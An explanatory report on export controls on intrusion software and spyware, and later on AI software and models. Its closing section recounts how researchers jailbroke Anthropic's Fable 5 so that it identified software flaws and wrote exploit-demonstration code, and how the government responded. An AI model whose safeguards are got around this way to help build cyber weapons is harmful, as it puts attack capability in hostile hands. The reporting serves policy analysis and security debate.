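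Bratus also objected to the first layer. BIS said the only defensive products it knew the rule would catch were those for penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own network. Bratus listed several others. Antivirus companies run malicious programs inside "sandboxes", sealed environments built to communicate with the programs. Cisco had released a tool that used a flaw in a piece of ransomware to recover victims' files. Some university groups were writing software that generates exploits automatically, to show which flaws are serious. Some of these products might have escaped the rule under the "specially designed" test, but their makers would have had to check each one.

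BIS also confirmed that its deemed export rule would apply to foreign students and employees. A professor working under a confidentiality agreement might therefore need a licence to discuss a technique with a foreign doctoral student in the same laboratory. Bratus, who had many foreign students, expected this to cut university groups off from companies that could not agree to full publication.

The companies had similar complaints. According to Ruohonen and Kimppa, a Google spokesperson called the rules dangerously broad and vague, and Synack, FireEye and other security firms formed a coalition to oppose the rules. Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies, described a US company that wants its foreign subsidiary to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. The company would need a licence to send the subsidiary the testing tool. Arce thought getting the licence could take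 from days to several weeks, while attackers were already using the flaw.

The Swiss-based researcher worried more about the power licensing gives governments. The blog post describes a scenario in which an intelligence service visits a researcher, points out that he has been breaking export law, and offers him future permits if it can use his exploits for three months before anyone fixes the flaws. The post treats exploits themselves as controlled. The Wassenaar text does not control them, but a government could use the control on technology in much the same way. BIS's power to demand source code made this fear more plausible in the United States. BIS replied that it expected few, if any, applications for products with zero-day capabilities.

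### The case for a narrower control

The human rights groups agreed with many of these criticisms but did not want BIS to abandon the control. In their joint comments with Anderson, they asked BIS to restore the mass-market exception, issue broad licences for testing tools sold to non-government users, and delete the undefined terms "rootkit" and "zero-day". They wanted the control on technology to apply only to transfers made to government users or for military or law enforcement purposes.

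The joint comments focused on the buyer because of Hacking Team's internal documents, which someone leaked in July 2015, two weeks before the comment deadline. The emails showed what exploit brokers sent the company when selling it a vulnerability, and the joint comments found this material not very different from an ordinary report of a serious flaw. A researcher warning Microsoft and a broker supplying a spyware company may both send a description and some working code. The two differ in who receives the material and under what contract, so no technical definition can separate them. The comments added that an expert can usually work out the technique from the exploit code, so controlling the explanation while leaving the code uncontrolled had little point.

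This argument is stronger than the claim that BIS merely chose its words badly, because it implies that better technical wording would not have solved the problem. But a test based on the buyer has problems too. National computer emergency teams are government bodies that need to hear about flaws, and some may have to pass what they learn to intelligence agencies. In repressive countries, telephone companies may carry out surveillance for the state, yet BIS's existing definition of a government user excluded them. The joint comments proposed also considering the end use and how the seller advertises the product.

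The split between the EFF and other rights groups was less clear than Ruohonen and Kimppa describe. In their account, the EFF sided with the security industry while the other groups favored controls, but the EFF also signed the joint comments. In that document, at least, it opposed the breadth of BIS's proposal but not every control on spyware.

### Evidence that the control deterred research

BIS withdrew its proposal before it took effect, so the comments are mostly predictions. Threatpost, a security news site, reported "hundreds of submissions", mainly from researchers and companies worried about vague language and the effect on security work. The concern was widespread, but the commenters stood to lose from the rule, and BIS had asked them to describe possible harms. The more specific comments are still good evidence of how security research works and how experts understood the text,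 but not of how many vulnerability reports the rule would have stopped.

The control did have some effects in countries that had already adopted it. The clearest involved Hewlett-Packard (HP), whose Zero Day Initiative ran Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into popular products for prizes. HP bought every flaw that contestants demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the vendor. In September 2015 it pulled out of the mobile version of the contest, scheduled for Tokyo that November. HP blamed the difficulty of getting "real-time import/export licenses", in a statement quoted by SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. Jewel Timpe, a research manager at HP, told Threatpost that there was no clear way to transfer the findings quickly enough, and called the withdrawal a business and legal risk decision.

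The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, called HP's withdrawal the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording in Ruiu (2015), *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, and said the contest would go on with other sponsors. News reports put HP's legal costs at more than $1 million, a figure Timpe would not confirm. The withdrawal is good evidence that the control deterred a large company with access to expert lawyers, but weaker evidence of lost research, because the contestants could still report the flaws they found in other ways. The obstacle also did not last. *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced that the Zero Day Initiative would hold the contest there that November, with more than $500,000 in prizes. That was a month before Wassenaar's members amended the text to exempt vulnerability disclosure.

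The second case is more ambiguous. Grant Willcox, an undergraduate at the University of Northumbria in England, studied ways to bypass EMET, a free Microsoft tool that makes programs harder to exploit. He left several pages of exploits out of the dissertation he put online. In The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015), he blamed both Wassenaar and the university's ethics board. The board had refused public release because it feared the consequences for the university if an attacker used the exploits against a company. He then considered sharing them only with trusted researchers, but concluded that sending them outside the UK would require a licence.

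The control allowed publication, so Wassenaar did not prevent Willcox from publishing his work. Threatpost reported that he had done the legal research himself, and that when he asked the British customs authority for advice, it referred him to another department without clarifying his position. He also mistakenly believed that exploits themselves were controlled. The control did seem to discourage him from sharing the work privately with foreign experts, but partly because of this mistake, which nobody in authority corrected. Cornell had been similarly cautious when it withdrew its invitation to an East European guest.

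Even the organisers of Pwn2Own seem to have misunderstood the text. Before the March 2015 contest in Vancouver, they warned entrants that "exploits are export controlled items" and told them to consult lawyers, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*. A rule can deter people from lawful work if specialists cannot tell what it covers. Moussouris, who joined the US delegation to Wassenaar, thought the situation was less dire than outsiders had been led to believe, according to Pindrop.

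The control may also have affected the trade it was aimed at, though not in the way its drafters hoped. VUPEN, a French company that sold exploits to governments, announced in November 2014 that it was closing its French operations and moving to Singapore, which does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the control prompted the move.

No published study appears to have measured how the 2013 control affected the supply of security research. The Carnegie Endowment (2016), a think tank, noted the lack of comprehensive data on such new markets during the debate. The closest quantitative evidence concerns a different law. Since September 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, and many observers expected Chinese researchers to disclose fewer flaws to foreign vendors. Scott, Brackett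 and colleagues (2022), in *Dragon tails*, examined about 24,000 records of reported flaws from Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5, looking for a drop around the dates when China drafted, published and enacted the rule. The effects they found were smaller and less consistent than expected. The records were messy, and a duty to report differs from a licence requirement, so the result is only a mild reason to doubt the most pessimistic predictions about Wassenaar.

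In interviews for a study described by Lawfare, however, security researchers said that legal risks had led them to abandon projects, avoid whole subjects or keep flaws they found to themselves. Interviews can reveal harm that vendors' records would miss, because those records do not include work that nobody started. But the researchers were talking about legal risk in general, so their answers do not show how much of it came from export controls.

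### Countries that had already adopted the text

By 2015 most of Wassenaar's other members had put the control into their own law. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reported that all the EU members had done so "as a matter of course", while American officials were fighting both industry and civil liberties groups over it. Ruohonen and Kimppa found that the 2013 amendment attracted little press attention until BIS published its proposal.

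The difference was partly in the rules. Wassenaar's general note on software exempts mass-market products, and the joint comments criticised BIS for departing from that note and from other countries' practice. BIS also said explicitly that the control covered proprietary research and penetration-testing products, whereas readers of the Wassenaar text had to infer this.

On private disclosure, however, European law was probably stricter, because under the European Commission's later guidance a plan to publish does not exempt a disclosure from control. A German researcher who explained an exploit to an American vendor and planned to publish a month later would have had less protection than BIS's answers gave an American who did the same with a German vendor. The control drew less protest in Europe, but that is weak evidence that it was harmless there. Researchers may not have known about it,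 or officials may have chosen not to enforce it against them.

The control's effects depended a great deal on how each country administered it. HP took part in the contest in Vancouver in March 2015 but not the one in Tokyo, because it found Canada's version of the control much clearer than Japan's. BIS could have made the American version easier to comply with by adding exceptions and clearer guidance, but it could not change the Wassenaar definition without the other members' agreement.

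## How the intrusion software control was rewritten and what it covers now

BIS withdrew its proposal in July 2015, but the United States had already agreed with its Wassenaar partners to control spyware tools, using a text that its own security industry considered unworkable. American negotiators spent most of the next two years getting that text changed. BIS then took almost four more years to add the revised text to the EAR, along with a licence exception that removed most of the remaining burden.

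### The decision to renegotiate

More than a hundred members of Congress asked Susan Rice, President Barack Obama's national security adviser, to intervene against the proposal. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export administration, told two House subcommittees in January 2016 that virtually all of the more than 260 comments on the proposal were negative (Hall, 2016, *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*).

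On 1 March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, told companies and trade associations that the United States had asked Wassenaar to eliminate the control on technology for developing intrusion software. She promised only further discussion of the tools that command and deliver it. Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin (2019), in *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, write that she committed to seeking the deletion of all the intrusion software controls, but her commitment is narrower in the passage that appears in the Carnegie Endowment's *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016).

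Representative Jim Langevin, who co-chaired the Congressional Cybersecurity Caucus, called the announcement a major victory. In a statement printed in the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2016), he said there was "simply no way to interpret the plain language" without covering important security products. If he was right, BIS could not have solved the problem by redrafting its own rule.

### Why the agreed text was hard to change

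All 41 members had to approve any change, and most had already put the 2013 text into their own law. Lichtenbaum and colleagues explain that the Wassenaar list takes effect automatically in some countries and the European Union generally copies it word for word. The United States reviews each amendment first and often adjusts the wording, so American companies could object to a draft before the control took effect in the United States. By the time Pritzker wrote, other governments had been applying the control for a year or more. They would have had to amend a law already in force to solve what looked like an American problem. The Carnegie Endowment thought major revisions were infeasible for this reason.

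Wassenaar also changes its lists only once a year, at a plenary meeting each December, so a failed proposal has to wait another year.

Two outside experts, Katie Moussouris and Iain Mulholland, helped the State and Commerce Departments' negotiators and attended the technical working group from June 2016. Moussouris writes in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* (The Hill) that they did not represent any government department and that their job was to explain how people actually report flaws and respond to attacks.

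Wassenaar members did not agree to remove the technology control at their December 2016 plenary. Federal Times' *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools* (2016) presented the outcome as a defeat, although it also quoted Moussouris as saying that members had tightened the wording on tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for that plenary confirms that members amended the opening text of both entries on tools. They made this change in December 2016, although BIS later dated it to December 2017.

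The negotiators got most of the rest in December 2017, as exemptions. Arms control officials are generally reluctant to exempt an item based on its intended use. Moussouris told CyberScoop, in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy*, that they consider this "end-use decontrol" too easy to get around. The delegation persuaded them with specific technical examples. In an attack like WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread worldwide in May 2017, defenders in many countries share the malicious code and their analysis of it within hours, and no licensing office could keep up.

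Moussouris estimated that 90% of the work went into definitions. Members did not agree on whether "technology" includes software, or whether "software" means source code or compiled code.

### What each change released

The 2013 text covered tools for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. The 2016 version covers tools for its "generation, command and control, or delivery". Antivirus sandboxes arguably fitted the old wording because they communicate with malicious programs. The new wording still fits a spyware operator's console, but it fits sandboxes much less well because they do not direct an attack.

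Many penetration-testing products are still covered because they also launch and direct exploits. In slides for the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), John King, a British export control official, listed such products and commercial malware kits for law enforcement as examples of controlled items. His examples of uncontrolled items were malware samples, open-source testing tools and bug bounty reports, which researchers send to companies that pay to learn about flaws.

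King's slides date from July 2017, five months before Wassenaar exempted vulnerability disclosure. British officials apparently already thought ordinary reports were not controlled, so for British researchers the exemption may have clarified the law more than it changed it. That clarity would have helped Grant Willcox, the Northumbria student, two years earlier.

The second change exempted software that only provides updates or upgrades authorised by the owner or operator of the system receiving them. Such software resembles a program that delivers intrusion software, because both send code to another machine and change how it behaves. The exemption does not cover a program that updates intrusion software, or one that turns a harmless program into intrusion software.

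The third change mattered most to researchers. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for the December 2017 plenary lists new notes and definitions in the technology entry, which exempt two activities:

- "Vulnerability disclosure" means identifying or reporting a vulnerability to the people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it.
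- "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people or organisations responsible for dealing with it.

Both definitions depend on the recipient's job and the purpose of the exchange. They therefore distinguish a researcher warning a vendor from a broker supplying a spyware company, as Anderson and the human rights groups had wanted in 2015.

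The exemptions apply to technology, not to the tools themselves. They also do not cover two researchers who exchange techniques when neither is responsible for fixing anything. Another note preserves national authorities' right to check compliance. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, pointed out that the members had not explained how the exemptions apply to particular types of items. The members also left the definition of intrusion software unchanged, which Symantec's Bill Wright told CyberScoop was the basic problem.

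### The American rule and License Exception ACE

When BIS updated the control list in October 2018 to match Wassenaar's 2017 decisions, it left out the improved intrusion software entries. It added them in an interim rule published on 21 October 2021 (Federal Register, 2021), which took effect on 7 March 2022. BIS received 12 comments on the interim rule, compared with almost 300 in 2015, and revised the rule in May 2022 (Federal Register, 2022).

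The new entries are 4A005 for equipment, 4D004 for software and 4E001.c for technology for developing intrusion software. Another part of 4E001 covers technology for the tools. Exporting items in these entries nominally requires a licence for almost every country, but BIS created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) to remove the requirement for most transactions. Exporters who qualify can use it without filing anything with BIS.

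The exporter first checks that the item is on the list at all, since published material and technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response are not. For a listed item, the current text in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* leads to four questions:

1. Is the destination embargoed, as Cuba and Iran are? If so, ACE is unavailable.
2. Is the recipient a "government end user" of a country in Group D? If so, ACE is unavailable, with narrow exceptions. Group D contains countries that raise concerns about national security or about nuclear, chemical, biological or missile proliferation, and countries under a US arms embargo.
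3. Is the recipient a private person or company in a country that is in Group D for national security reasons, such as China, or because of an arms embargo? If so, ACE is available for intrusion tools only if the recipient is a US company's subsidiary, a bank or other financial firm, an insurer or a civilian medical institution, or if the purpose is vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
4. Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data without permission from whoever owns or runs the system? If so, ACE is unavailable for any recipient anywhere.

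The exceptions in the second question apply to countries that are in Group D but also on a list of friendlier states. In 2021 these were Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Their national incident response teams can receive tools for defensive work, and their police and courts can receive digital evidence of attacks on the favored kinds of company.

The third question does not apply to deemed exports. The professor in Bratus's objection can now discuss an unpublished technique with a foreign doctoral student without a licence, unless the student comes from an embargoed country, acts for a Group D government, or gives the professor reason to expect misuse. The company that Iván Arce described can also normally send a testing tool to its foreign subsidiary immediately during an attack.

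The hardest term to apply is "government end user", which includes anyone acting on behalf of a government. Commenters called it vague, and in 2022 BIS added a list of examples, including state research institutions and telephone companies in which a government owns at least 25% of the voting shares. One company warned that having to check people's government ties would discourage work with foreign researchers and bug bounty hunters. BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check these ties, but kept the requirement so that governments could not obtain tools through intermediaries.

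BIS also prevented companies from avoiding the fourth question by adding encryption to their products. Many testing tools contain encryption, which puts them in the older encryption entries, with their own licence exception. The 2022 revision added the same limit on misuse to that exception.

### A private report to a foreign vendor

Under the 2015 proposal, an American researcher with an exploit for German software might have needed a licence to explain it to the vendor in confidence, with no plan to publish. According to BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs*, she now needs no authorisation. The flaw and the exploit code were never controlled, and her explanation is exempt because she is giving it to the vendor so that the vendor can fix the flaw.

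The answer should be the same if the vendor is Chinese, even a state-owned one, because the 2021 rule makes clear that the technology exemption applies regardless of the type of recipient. But if she also sends a listed tool for delivering exploits, she has to go through the four questions. She can use ACE to send the tool to a private Chinese vendor for this purpose, but not to a state-owned one that counts as a government end user. BIS states in its FAQs that exports to such recipients require a licence "even if the export is for" vulnerability disclosure, and a hurried reader could easily misread this as covering her written explanation too.

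### Training that officials attend

In another of BIS's examples, an American security professional agrees to train the defensive staff of a corporate partner in a Group D country. The partner then mentions that a few government officials will attend, along with technical experts who advise the government.

ACE would cover the training if only the company's defenders attended. With the officials present, BIS says the trainer needs a licence, even though the material and stated purpose are the same, because ACE excludes those officials. It also excludes the advisers, who count as government end users because they work on the government's behalf.

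The trainer could probably avoid the problem by using only published material while the officials are in the room. For other training, BIS tells exporters to consider who is being trained and why, what they will learn, and what they will do with it. Teaching a foreign organisation to exploit a flaw for offensive operations does not qualify for ACE or the exemptions.

### An unpublished exploit

The third case is a researcher who has written a working exploit and kept it private. BIS says the exploit is not on the list and is therefore EAR99, even if it is secret and uses a flaw nobody else knows about. BIS treats a program the same way if it is both intrusion software and a means of controlling other intrusion software. However, some exploits for military use fall under the State Department's arms regulations instead.

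4E001.c covers unpublished information about how to develop the exploit, unless the researcher shares it for disclosure or incident response. An American therefore faces fewer restrictions on selling the exploit to a foreign broker than on explaining to the broker how to write one. The rule still makes the distinction that Bratus and the human rights groups criticised in 2015, but it no longer hinders a researcher who wants a flaw fixed.

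BIS seems to have dropped its 2015 plan to ask licence applicants for source code, since it now says in its FAQs that it would not ask a company for the technical details of an exploitable flaw.

### Whether the control reaches commercial spyware

On paper, 4D004 covers the console for infecting and controlling phones. A company selling it for covert surveillance cannot use licence exception ACE, wherever the customer is, because it knows the customer will take data from phones without their owners' permission. The text makes no exception for police with a warrant. An American spyware company would therefore need a licence to sell even to most friendly democracies, while a company that tests its clients' networks at their request usually would not. The rewritten control fits the 2013 drafters' purpose much better than BIS's first proposal did.

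The entries do not cover exploits, though a spyware company needs a steady supply of them. The EAR also do not control services, and BIS confirms in its FAQs that running testing software from a server in the United States is not an export. By that reasoning, an American company that broke into phones for a foreign client from a console in the United States might not be exporting anything, though it could well violate other laws.

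A larger limit is that most of the notorious spyware companies are not American. Whether the Wassenaar text restrains them depends on the governments that license them, and those governments' early record was poor. The Carnegie Endowment cites testimony that Italy gave Hacking Team a blanket licence to sell around the world. Italy revoked the licence in 2016, so the control did give officials a way to act after the leaked emails embarrassed them. Israel, home to several of the best-known spyware companies, is not a Wassenaar member but applies its lists voluntarily. According to Hinck, Israel tried to define intrusion software more rigorously in early 2016, then relaxed its licensing a few months later.

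The United States has restricted exports to some foreign companies by name. In November 2021, two weeks after publishing the interim rule, BIS put the Israeli spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru on the Entity List, along with a Russian and a Singaporean company. In July 2023 it added Intellexa and Cytrox, which were behind the Predator spyware. NSO's listing extended the licence requirement to every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, so an American would need a licence to sell NSO an exploit, even though the technical entries don't cover that sale. A listing does not stop a company from selling its own product.

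The European Union took a third approach in its 2021 regulation on dual-use exports. Besides copying the Wassenaar entries, the regulation can require a licence for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which it defines as items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through their data. The requirement applies when a national authority tells the exporter that the items may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a use must report it to the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. This rule describes the harm more directly than a list of software functions does, but it works only if someone learns what the customer plans to do and acts on it.

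There is little public evidence of how many sales these rules have stopped. BIS forecast 170 additional licence applications a year, but it does not appear to have published a count of the licences it has granted or refused under the new entries. The forecast is also weak. For 120 of the applications, BIS counted recent shipments to restricted countries under existing entries, which also cover many unrelated products. It got the other 50 by applying assumed percentages to total American exports of telecommunications and computer services. One commenter called the resulting paperwork cost of $2,520 a year a gross underestimate, but nobody offered BIS a better figure.

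The trade has continued. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that spyware from Paragon, a company founded in Israel, had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. In November 2026 the French foreign ministry said that any actor could now buy the ability to penetrate a phone silently "off the shelf" (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Together these statements make it hard to argue that export controls have contained the market, though they don't show what it would look like without the controls.

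### Recent changes and remaining objections

BIS did not amend ACE between May 2022 and August 2026. The European Union updated its control list in September 2026, but the additions described in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) concern chipmaking, advanced computing and similar fields.

Most of the new activity has been voluntary. Britain and France lead the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort to restrain the spyware trade. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) advises governments that support the process's code of practice on using export controls against misuse. On 11 November 2026, 14 governments in the process adopted guidelines for companies in the trade. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a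 credible risk. Martin reports that the guidelines carry no penalties and rely on pressure from the governments that buy the tools and license their export. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that the United States joined Britain and France in backing the guidelines, but that human rights groups said they fell short.

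Those groups also have reason to be dissatisfied with the American rule. Commerce announced it under the title *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021), but the entries list national security and anti-terrorism as the reasons for control. Group D is based mostly on concerns about weapons and military rivals, so it is a poor guide to which governments spy on journalists. In 2016 the Carnegie Endowment suggested sorting countries by their human rights records. Sales to countries that had already misused such technology would face a presumption of denial, while exporters would only have to notify the government of other sales.

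Security companies and researchers object mainly to the complexity. In *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), DLA Piper called ACE highly fact-specific and thought this would limit it to a narrow subset of transactions. Commenters also asked BIS to exempt the routine exchange of exploit techniques between researchers, whether or not anyone was fixing a particular flaw. BIS refused, saying that much of what they described was not controlled anyway.

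The EFF asked for a narrower control in 2015 but took a harder line the following year. In *Now Can We Please Just Stop Trying to Ban Software?*, it called export controls "simply the wrong tool for the job" and pointed to lawsuits on behalf of victims, including an Ethiopian-American targeted with FinFisher's spyware. Licensing is supposed to prevent such harm, whereas a lawsuit cannot begin until someone has been harmed and has found out about it.

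## How US export controls have been applied to AI software and models

Between 2018 and 2026, the US Commerce Department made four attempts to bring AI software and models under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), separately from its controls on AI chips. The first began with a list of research fields, the second controlled a program with particular functions, and the third controlled the weights of very large models. The fourth was a private letter sent to one company in June 2026 about two named products. The company switched them off worldwide within hours.

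### The 2018 list of AI fields

In November 2018, BIS asked the public how to identify the emerging technologies covered by that year's Export Control Reform Act. Its notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), listed 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonics. The AI and machine learning category had 11 parts: neural networks and deep learning, genetic computation, reinforcement learning, computer vision, expert systems, speech and audio processing, natural language processing, planning, audio and video manipulation, AI cloud technologies, and AI chipsets.

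BIS's list mixed methods such as reinforcement learning, tasks such as computer vision and products such as chipsets. Its examples included machine translation and game playing, which were already in everyday use.

BIS called the categories representative and wanted help finding specific technologies within them that were essential to national security, rather than proposing to control whole fields. It also said it did not seek authority over anything the EAR exclude, such as fundamental research, so open university research would have stayed uncontrolled whatever BIS decided.

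Controls would have affected companies more. Under the 2018 act, BIS must require a licence to export any technology it identifies in this way to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. If BIS had listed "neural networks", an American company would have needed a licence to discuss its unpublished work on them with a Chinese engineer in the same office. The act also requires the government to consider whether other countries are developing a technology, how a control would affect American developers, and whether it would keep the technology from spreading. All three factors weigh against controlling a field like deep learning, in which researchers in many countries were already working and publishing.

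BIS expected the review to produce new control-list entries, but it never created one for any of the AI fields as a whole. Its first entry for a specific kind of AI software came just over a year later and was extremely narrow.

### Software for analysing satellite images

In January 2020 BIS issued *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), which created entry 0D521. The entry covers software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of points that map a surface). The software must also do all of the following:

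1. provide a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to make examples of what to look for and what to ignore;
2. adjust the positive examples to a common scale, colour and rotation;
3. train the network on the examples;
4. use the trained network to find the objects in other images by matching their rotational pattern.

An analyst could use such a program to mark a few dozen tanks in satellite photographs and have the computer search a whole region for more. This has obvious military value, and an engineer can check each criterion against the program. But the criteria are cumulative, and Wilson Sonsini's *Artificial Intelligence Software Controlled for Export Including to Foreign National Employees* advised that software missing any one of them probably fell outside the entry. A program with typed commands instead of a graphical interface would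 fall outside it, as would one built on a different kind of network. The entry covers only software. BIS added no matching entry for technology, so an engineer could explain the underlying method to a foreign colleague without a licence under 0D521.

Exporting the software to any country except Canada required a licence, and the only licence exception was for the US government. The law firm thought BIS was probably acting on its 2018 notice. However, BIS used a series of temporary entries dating from 2012, which lets it control an item at once while it seeks agreement from other countries. An item in this series becomes EAR99 after a year unless BIS moves it to a permanent entry or extends the control. BIS can extend the control only if the United States has proposed a multilateral one, and it said it planned to propose one to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

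The current status of 0D521 is unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) extended the control in January 2022, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software* gives the new end date as 5 January 2023. BIS's table of temporary entries still listed the software in May 2024, but this doesn't prove the control was in force, because the same table listed an epoxy whose control was due to end in November 2016. If BIS neither extended the entry again nor replaced it, the software has been EAR99 since January 2023.

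### Model weights above a compute threshold

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its AI diffusion rule, which created entry 4E091 to control the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A developer could therefore avoid the control, even for its largest model, by letting anyone download and redistribute the weights.

Counting operations is practical because a developer can estimate the total before training begins and check it afterwards against its own records, without anyone having to agree on what the finished model can do. But the count is only a proxy for capability, as the example of the more efficient training method showed.

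President Donald Trump's administration never enforced the rule. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". The text stayed in the EAR for another 18 months, though many later accounts treat the rule as gone from May 2025. An officer who read only the regulations could have concluded that exporting such weights needed a licence, even though BIS had promised not to require one.

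BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The interim rule amends the control list and the glossary. Its summary does not mention 4E091 by number, but the entry was part of the diffusion rule, so it should no longer be in the EAR.

### The letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The fourth attempt concerned Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On 9 June 2026 it released two versions of one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

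At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central passage, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before exporting either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to foreign users in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

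The document was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence, without publishing a rule. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the Anthropic letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

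Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirements. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

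### The two accounts of the danger

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The immediate cause seems to have been a "jailbreak" that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found for Fable 5. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

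*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to Sacks, the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and officials turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* gives another reason for the controls, a concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

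Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It had led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise with eight other models, including older and weaker ones, and says all of them could produce the same demonstration. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

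Anthropic and the government roughly agree on what the Amazon researchers did but disagree about how much it mattered. Anthropic's comparison is relevant evidence, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it only gives access to abilities attackers can get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of business at stake. The government published no technical evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, and he named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that assesses models. Anthropic says researchers from that center tested its safeguards from before and after the episode and considered both extraordinarily strong.

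Either account could explain why the restrictions ended after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

### The legal authorities Commerce cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military intelligence user, or be put to a military intelligence use, in certain countries. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

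Neither provision fits Lutnick's letter well. The EAR provision is designed for private notices to one company, but it concerns particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. The statute has no such geographical limit, but it requires an interagency and public notice procedure for identifying emerging technologies. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether the department had followed that procedure. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions removed.

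Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that is-informed letters do not need one. His explanation may answer the question for the EAR provision, but not for the statute.

Both provisions also apply only to exports and other transfers, so even if Lutnick used them properly, Commerce still had to show that Anthropic was exporting something when a foreign customer typed a question into Fable 5.

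### Whether Anthropic exported weights or outputs

The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as technology, but Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would not justify cutting off a customer in Canada. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would affect only Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

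Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown describes this as the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology. The EAR do list "models" among the forms technology can take, but the firm notes that the word has been there since at least 1996 and so was not written with AI models in mind.

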